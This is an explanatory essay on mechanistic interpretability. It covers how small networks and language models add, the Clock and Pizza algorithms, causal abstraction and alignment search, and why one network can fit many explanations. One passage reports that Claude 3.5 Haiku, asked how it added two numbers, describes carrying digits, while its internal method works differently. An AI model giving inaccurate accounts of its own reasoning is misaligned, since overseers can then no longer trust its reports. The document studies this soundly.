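Addition is a good test of how far researchers can get with these steps, because they already know what function the network computes and can concentrate on how it does so. Marr also used addition as an example when he described the cash register. Networks that learn to add don't have to carry digits as the register does, and researchers have worked out almost completely the procedure that one small network uses.

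### Adding on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again at 0 after 112. For example, 50 + 80 makes 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all of the others correctly too.

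They concluded that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by turning. Picture a circle with 113 equally spaced positions. Its frequency, *k*, is the number of positions between one number and the next, so the number *n* sits *k* × *n* positions from the start, going round as often as necessary. One of the network's frequencies was 14. On that circle, 50 + 80 works like this:

1. Place both numbers. 50 sits at 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns and 22 positions. 80 sits at 14 × 80 = 1,120, which is nine full turns and 103 positions.
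2. Add the positions. 22 + 103 = 125, which is one full turn and 12 positions.
3. Score every possible answer by how close it sits to that point. 17 sits at 14 × 17 = 238, which is two full turns and 12 positions, so it matches exactly.

The network does all this with sines and cosines. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113 be the angle between one number and the next, about 44.6 degrees when *k* is 14. The network stores *a* as the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two identities of school trigonometry:

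cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The coordinates of 50 are 0.341 and 0.940, and those of 80 are 0.849 and −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, and the second gives about 0.619. These are also the coordinates of 17. The score of a candidate answer *c* is then

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

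For 17 this is 0.786² + 0.619², which comes to 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

One circle isn't enough, though. With a frequency of 14, the number 25 sits right next to 17 and scores 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could put it ahead. A different frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a circle on which 12 and 14 score almost as well as the right answer, 13. The solution is to use several circles and add up the scores, since an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies:

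| Candidate answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, while the table weights them equally. Even 33, which scores high on three of the circles, gets only about half of 17's total.

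### How secure the result is

Activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. This first clue was only suggestive, so Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and its prediction error on unseen sums was about a fifth of the network's. So the network seems to implement a slightly noisy version of the algorithm, and the noise makes its predictions worse.

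Ablations supported the same conclusion. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing everything except those frequencies from the scores reduced the error by 70 percent.

The account also covers most of the neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple combination of waves at a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 activations with these combinations raised the error by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. Two of the attention heads do some of the multiplying that the identities require, and the other two amplify the inputs. The account is much more complete than the circuit for "Mary" in GPT-2, which left out the neurons.

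Knowing the algorithm also helped solve a puzzle about training. The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through them, but its accuracy on other sums rose sharply only around pass 10,000. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking". Because Nanda and colleagues knew what the network's five final frequencies were for, they thought to measure how well it would do at each stage using only those frequencies. They found that this performance was improving well before the jump, which came while training was removing the memorised answers.

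### Where Marr's levels fall

At the computational level, this network adds modulo 113 because its trainers rewarded it only for that. The circles, the identities and the scoring of answers belong to the algorithmic level. The heads and neurons that do the multiplying implement this algorithm, and a chip in turn implements them.

The frequencies are harder to assign to one of Marr's levels. Marr put the choice of numerals at the algorithmic level, and choosing a frequency is rather like that choice, since it determines which numbers are easy to confuse. But Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each used a different set of three or four frequencies. They said that all five networks use the same algorithm. That seems right, but it means treating the frequencies as implementation details, and it isn't obvious which other differences between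 networks should be treated the same way.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to add with a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Their networks added modulo 59, but an ordinary clock face is enough to show how the two algorithms differ.

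On a clock, 10 + 3 makes 1. The Clock procedure adds the angles of 10 and 3, which are 300 and 90 degrees, to get 390. Subtracting a full turn leaves 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza procedure instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30, so the answer is again 1. Every other pair that makes 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, either at 15 degrees or on the far side at 195, which doubles to 390, or 30 again. Each answer therefore has a pair of opposite slices, and the network has to determine which pair the midpoint falls in.

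The weakness of the Pizza procedure is numbers that face each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This shows up in the formulas for the score of an answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and 0 when they are opposite on the circle, so a single circle gives no information about the sum of opposite numbers. Networks solve this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

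Both kinds of network get every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by the score each gives the correct answer. Under the Clock formula this score is always 1, while under the Pizza formula it depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. They measured how much the score varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio, which they called distance irrelevance, should be low for a Pizza and high for a Clock. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant value, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

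The second test was whether a small change to *a*'s coordinates affects an answer's score the same way as the same change to *b*'s. This should hold in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock. On a scale where 100 percent is perfect symmetry, the network with constant attention scored 99 percent and the one with ordinary attention 33 percent.

This difference probably arises because the Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes easy by multiplying information from one input by a weight that depends on another. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a pair of neurons can supply, one active when a quantity is positive and the other when it is negative.

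Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partly fixed. Most were clearly Clocks or Pizzas, but some may have been hybrids that use the Clock algorithm on one circle and the Pizza algorithm on another. Many were neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments placed the numbers on clean circles, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did.

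A high percentage of explained variation is good evidence for an algorithm only if it is higher than a plausible rival's. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained 75 percent of the variation in the network's scores. That would look like a good fit if the Pizza formula, which explained 99 percent, were unknown. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports something similar for artificial data, where the mathematical building blocks of either algorithm explain 81 percent of the variation produced by the other.

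### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number could be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

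A prime number such as 113 can't be divided evenly into 7s and 13s like this, but overlapping groups work similarly. On the circle with frequency 14, the closest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. A neuron tuned to this part of the circle narrows the answer to roughly that group. On the circle with frequency 35, the closest neighbours of 17 are 59 and 88, so another neuron narrows the answer to a different group that also contains 17. With enough circles, only one answer belongs to all the groups.

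According to McCracken and colleagues, Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all do this, at depths of one to four layers. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and found the same pattern in trained networks. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, which fits the comparison with the theorem.

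Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network and plotted the total input to each group of neurons that share a frequency. Every pair of numbers gave a point inside a disc, as in a Pizza. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect from those with constant attention.

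This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin in nearly the same way, but the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores remains. The evidence also depends on a disputed description of the neurons. Nanda and colleagues described most of them with products of waves in *a* and *b*, while McCracken and colleagues found that a plain sum of the two waves fits the first layer well. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a weakness in the distance test. In a design that feeds the two numbers in side by side, the scores hardly depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, yet the network doesn't add angles as a Clock would. High distance irrelevance, such as the 0.976 to 0.990 that *Grokking Can Be Steered* found in all its networks, is therefore stronger evidence against a Pizza than for a Clock.

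McCracken and colleagues suggest in an appendix that their abstract algorithm belongs to Marr's computational level, but it belongs to the algorithmic level, at least as Marr used the terms. All of these networks compute addition, and "narrow the answer down with overlapping groups" describes how they do it. That description is coarse enough to cover several algorithms, much as "put the list in order by repeatedly splitting it" covers several sorting methods.

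The number of algorithms depends on how finely we describe them. The coarsest description gives one, a finer one gives at least two, and one that includes the frequencies gives nearly as many as there are trained networks. Each description predicts something that the coarser ones don't, so the choice between them depends on what we want to predict. The overlapping groups predict how many frequencies a network will need as the modulus grows. Only the Pizza formula predicts that a network cut down to one circle will fail on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of it, which Zhong and colleagues confirmed. To predict that a particular network will confuse 17 with 25 if it loses four of its circles, we need to know that the remaining frequency is 14.

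### How language models add

A network trained only to add modulo 113 is likely to learn a neat method. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have described the models' methods in several ways.

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb. For example, a neuron might be active whenever one of the numbers lies in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that are plausible for that range. No rule is reliable by itself, but together they tend to give the correct answer the highest score.

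Other researchers found a method closer to the one small networks use. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on a helix. The helix is roughly like a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, where the direction you face shows the last digit and your height shows the size of the number. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions into the position of the sum. An earlier study found that layers of neurons use long waves to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers use short waves for the part that wraps around.

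In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum on one path and computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9 on another. Combining these gives 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the digits and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

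These accounts are closer than they sound. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but its activation is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons much like this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by turning six steps around that circle.

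The evidence comes mainly from activation patching. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114. Such patches produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases and never produced a month. A patch in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February.

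Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. The same 28 add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups whose activations repeat with different periods, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as expected of a model that adds in base ten. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit, so the Chinese Remainder Theorem would apply here exactly. I wouldn't make too much of this, because the researchers had to amplify these repeating patterns to ten times their normal strength to steer the model's answers reliably, and they suspect that these features alone may not determine what the later layers do.

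The result also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. Patching showed that when the model got months questions wrong, it had often computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into a month. A researcher who looked only at the circle of months could easily miss this, because the circle is present in the model but doesn't do the adding.

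### Carrying without digits

Carrying becomes a problem again in long sums. A child starts with the units and carries leftwards, but a language model usually writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Qwen3-4B handles these carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

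They argue that the model keeps a running estimate of how much is coming from the columns to the right, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount coming into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the carry makes 6, which matches the sum of 651.

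The model estimates the amount to carry, so its carry can be slightly wrong, unlike a cash register's, which is always a whole number. If the true amount is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.01, it will carry a 1 that it shouldn't, and the digit will be one too high. If the model adds this way, its mistakes should mostly be off by one and should cluster where the true amount is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. In many cases where the model wrote the wrong digit, they could also read the correct one from its activations, and they used this to correct some of the errors.

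An algorithmic explanation should account for the model's errors. The school method and the estimate compute the same function when both work correctly, but only the estimate explains which sums the model gets wrong.

### If there is no compact algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues' findings raise the possibility that some abilities have no compact algorithm, meaning one much shorter than a list of everything the parts do. There would still be a correct account of how the model adds, but it might consist of thousands of rules with no general idea behind them. Marr allowed for this in 1977, when he wrote that some problems may be solved by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is its own simplest description. He suggested protein folding as a possible example.

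In that case researchers would lose some of the main benefits of an explanation at the algorithmic level. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if a model uses a general addition algorithm, we have a reason to expect correct answers to sums nobody has tested, as long as the model keeps using it. A collection of separate rules gives us no such reason, because the rules may not cover the next sum. Comparing two models would also be hard, since they could have different rules and still get most of the same sums right.

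A model may also use a simple procedure for only some versions of a task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier research that found a small set of attention connections that bring together the numbers in a sum. These connections were sufficient for sums written in symbols, but not for word problems or computer code. A researcher who had tested only symbols might have wrongly concluded that they had found the model's algorithm for arithmetic in general.

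Still, it's risky to conclude that a network has no compact algorithm just because nobody has found one. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to have none. When researchers broke down their activations into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, the networks appeared to use every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers got this result because they had put the numbers in the wrong order.

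Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, 2 + 4 = 6, and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. This is correct, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 more than 7. If we arrange the numbers by exponent instead of size, multiplication becomes addition, and we can see that the networks use a few clean frequencies. Anyone who assumed that the numbers must be in their usual order would have missed this compact algorithm.

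Most abilities of language models probably fall somewhere in between. Llama has a small, general adder that it uses for at least four kinds of question, but it converts the results into months much less reliably. The adder could have a short explanation even if the rest of the process needs a long one.

### The same algorithm in different parts

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different systems use different parts to carry out the same function or algorithm. Clocks and Pizzas realise the same function, but whether they realise the same algorithm depends partly on how finely we describe them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides a clearer case. It trained an image generator to take pictures of numbers and produce a picture of their sum. The generator also turned the numbers into waves and combined them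 with the trigonometric identities.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and others as evidence for stable algorithms. The study examined how the Pythia models, a family of open language models of many sizes, complete the sentence about Mary and John. Larger models used the same algorithm as smaller ones but needed more components to carry it out. This algorithm differed slightly from the one GPT-2 uses, even though both families pick the right name.

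Such comparisons normally require someone to interpret both models first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without saying what it is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The test changes components outside each model's circuit to produce variants that should still work in the same way. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other model. The two models score near 1 if the model's own variants are closer only about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

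They first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer because they had written the algorithms themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network scored 0.01 on average.

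On the sentences about Mary and John, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches what researchers had found by studying the circuits directly. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters came out as equivalent to one with 2.8 billion, so interpreting the small one might be enough. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain some results, including unexpectedly high scores between two of the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 models. Their method also needs a circuit to start from, and if that circuit leaves out something important, some of the variants may not work in the same way.

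Two networks that sort the list in different ways scored 0.43 on average, much less than two networks that use the same procedure but far more than a network that sorts paired with one that counts. The two sorting networks use the same algorithm only if "sort the list, then check it" is a detailed enough description of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva accept this and define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that definitions without one lead to absurd results.

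## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

Sun and Toneva's test compares two models without naming the algorithm either one runs, but most researchers want to name it. Feucht and colleagues wrote that Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 before it answers "February". This claim requires more than a correct answer. Changing the 14 inside the model to a 15 should also change the answer to "March".

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn this idea into a general condition for saying that a system runs an algorithm. The condition resembles Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model match the mechanism it explains, but it is precise enough for a computer to check. Its mathematics comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a detailed one.

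### Intervening and translating

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from those of other variables. The cash register's procedure for adding two-digit numbers is an example. One of its variables is the carry, which is 0 or 1, and the carry's mechanism computes it from the two units digits. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weighted sums as its mechanisms.

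An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If we fix the carry at 0 while the register adds 37 and 25, we get 52 instead of 62. Activation patching is one kind of intervention.

To connect a network with an algorithm, we need a translation, τ, which turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. We also need a rule, ω, which pairs each intervention *i* on the network with an intervention ω(*i*) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

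τ(Run(network with *i*)) = Run(algorithm with ω(*i*))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both routes have to end in the same place. When there is no intervention, the condition requires only that the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. The other cases are about what would have happened if some intermediate step had gone differently, and these can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers.

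### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues take their example from animal psychology. In a task that David Premack introduced in 1983, the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if each pair contains two identical objects or each contains two different ones, so two identical shapes match two identical faces but not two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Some psychologists thought the task required symbols and that neural networks would never generalise on it properly.

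The obvious algorithm needs three logic gates. Let *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ be the four objects, each written as 0 or 1. Gate *B*₁ outputs 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄. Gate *C* compares *B*₁ with *B*₂ in the same way, so *C* = 1 means the pairs match.

Geiger and colleagues also present a small network with hand-picked weights that does the task. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons each and one output neuron, and every neuron replaces a negative total with 0. The first layer computes differences:

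*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)

*h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The sum *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is therefore 0 for an identical first pair and 1 for a different one, and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ does the same job for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output neuron gives these four numbers the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which makes the output

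*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

An output of 0 means "match", and anything above 0 means "no match". The minus signs are needed because when both pairs are different, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the total is −1.98, which the neuron turns into 0, the correct answer. With weights of +0.99, the output would be 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no match".

The translation reads *B*₁ as 1 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, *B*₂ as 1 if *h*₃ and *h*₄ are equal, and *C* as 1 if *y* is 0. The network's second layer has no counterpart in the circuit of gates. Two ordinary runs and a patched one show how the condition works:

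| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *p*, *q* | *y* | Network's answer | *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No match | 0, 1, 0 |
| Inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No match | 1, 0, 0 |
| Inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ patched in from 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Match | 1, 1, 1 |

In the patched run, we give the network the first input but overwrite *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from the second. The matching intervention on the circuit sets *B*₁ to 1. The network and the circuit then both output "match". Neither input produces that answer without the intervention, so the patch can't simply have copied an answer from the second run.

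We can tell that the condition always holds without trying every patch. Whichever inputs the activations come from, *p* and *q* can only be 0 or 1. The output is 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they aren't, which is how gate *C* behaves.

This argument covers only activations that binary inputs can produce. Suppose a researcher sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1, which no binary input does. Because they are equal, the translation would map them to an identical pair, but *p* is now 2. If the second pair is identical too, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no match", while the circuit gives "match". The definition allows the translation to be undefined for some activations, such as these.

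### Finding the variables in a trained network

In the hand-built network, each gate corresponds to its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a clear correspondence. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on the same task couldn't match the gates with separate sets of neurons. They succeeded only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer.

The layer with a rain direction, (1, 1), and a music direction, (1, −1), shows why rotating helps. Its activations are (2, 0) on a text about both subjects and (1, −1) on a text about music only. Suppose we want to remove rain from the first text by patching in activations from the second. If we patch only the first neuron, we get (1, 0), which contains both subjects at half strength. If we patch both neurons, we replace everything, including the music.

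So we use different coordinates, with the rain score as the sum of the two activations and the music score as the first minus the second. The text about both topics has a rain score of 2 and a music score of 2, and the text about music alone has a rain score of 0 and a music score of 2. In the text about both, we replace the rain score with 0 and keep the music score. Converting back gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the first neuron and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 for the second, which are the activations for music alone. Apart from their scale, the new axes are the old ones turned by 45 degrees.

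In a layer with thousands of neurons nobody can guess the right rotation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of coordinates for the variable to occupy.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
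3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives when its variable takes the source's value.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two answers closer, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.

If the rows of a matrix *Q* are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the patched activations are

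(*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) × base + *Q*ᵀ*Q* × source

The first term is the base without its component along those directions, and the second is the source's component along them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) therefore describes the method as activation patching in transformed coordinates. Researchers then score the rotation on held-out pairs of inputs by its interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

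The original method requires researchers to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns this number as well.

A perfect alignment score does not establish what a variable represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality and entailment between words (as "dog" entails "animal"). The entailment variable turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. The equality variable did not break down in this way, which is some evidence that the network computes equality as a separate step.

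### Can anything compute anything?

Philosophers have worried for decades that it is too easy to find a computation in a physical system. Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known arguments to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. For example, a cup of tea passes through a series of temperatures as it cools. We could label the first temperature "add 7 and 5", the next "write 2 and carry 1", and the one after that "add 3, 2 and 1". The cooling tea would then count as adding 37 and 25 if implementing a procedure only required states that we can label in the right order.

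David Chalmers and others replied that a system implementing an algorithm must also have separate parts for separate variables, and that it must be such that it would have behaved correctly in cases that didn't happen. The tea meets neither requirement, because nobody can make it add 37 and 26 instead, or change only the carry. Causal abstraction imposes both requirements, so it seemed to avoid the objection.

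Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it isn't safe if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function instead of just a rotation. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
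3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces that answer.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Any such network implements every algorithm for that task, as long as the patches use values that actual inputs can produce. So if the assumptions hold for a network that compares pairs, it implements both the three-gate circuit and every alternative that fits.

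The proof relies on placing few restrictions on the map. Each layer still contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough function can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from that layer's activations. Patching then creates combinations of values that no input produces. The map has to convert these combinations back into activations, and because they never occur in ordinary runs, we can choose which activations it converts them into. By the third assumption, some activations will make the network give the same answer as the algorithm, so we choose those. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and then makes the network produce it.

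The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. They admit that the third can fail, because some language models can never rank certain words first.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so they also ran experiments. They tried to align networks with algorithms using three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one (a rotation or reflection), and a non-linear one (a reversible neural network). In their version of the task with two pairs, each object was a list of four random numbers. With linear maps, the accuracy of the three-gate algorithm dropped substantially in the network's third layer. With non-linear maps, it was almost perfect in every layer.

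They then repeated the analysis on untrained networks. On the task with two pairs, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy with a network that had random weights. They also tested Pythia models of four sizes on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, even though only the two larger sizes learn the task when fully trained. For the two smaller sizes, the alignment was worse after training than before.

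These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the experiments show a wider problem than the theorem does. A researcher who relied on a powerful map and a perfect score could report that a model uses a sensible procedure for choosing names even though it can't choose them.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing in a single final step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples with over 99 percent accuracy, but on 1.28 million it never got above 55 percent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small for the very complicated function it needed. The difficulty of finding such maps, which Geiger and colleagues stress, ruled out only one of the three algorithms in this experiment.

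### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations would remain even if we banned powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands without changing the coordinates. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it.

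They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked from algorithms to neurons. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these formulas use different intermediate steps. The researchers counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could compute. They chose two and searched for sets of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms had matches with perfect scores, 159 in total.

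As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

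These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain two copies of an algorithm. A circuit that works in isolation may also not be the one the whole network uses, and further experiments might rule it out. However, the search that started from algorithms used patching, and two different algorithms still passed. As with Clocks and Pizzas, a coarser description might cover both, though it would give less detail about the intermediate steps.

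Méloux and colleagues are unsure how much it matters whether a network has a single explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that works. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. People who want a single explanation often suggest choosing the simplest, but in these experiments this did not narrow the choice to one. It would also be odd to reject a quite different explanation because its circuit has one more neuron.

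### Allowing only linear maps

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues is to go back to rotations and other linear maps. The best evidence for doing so comes from another of their experiments, in which they had trained the networks to use a particular algorithm and so knew the right answer.

The task involved three pairs of objects. The answer was "yes" if the two objects in the second pair were identical and the same was true of at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether this holds for both the first and second pairs, checks whether it holds for both the second and third, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether it holds for the second pair, checks whether it holds for the first or third, and answers "yes" only if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

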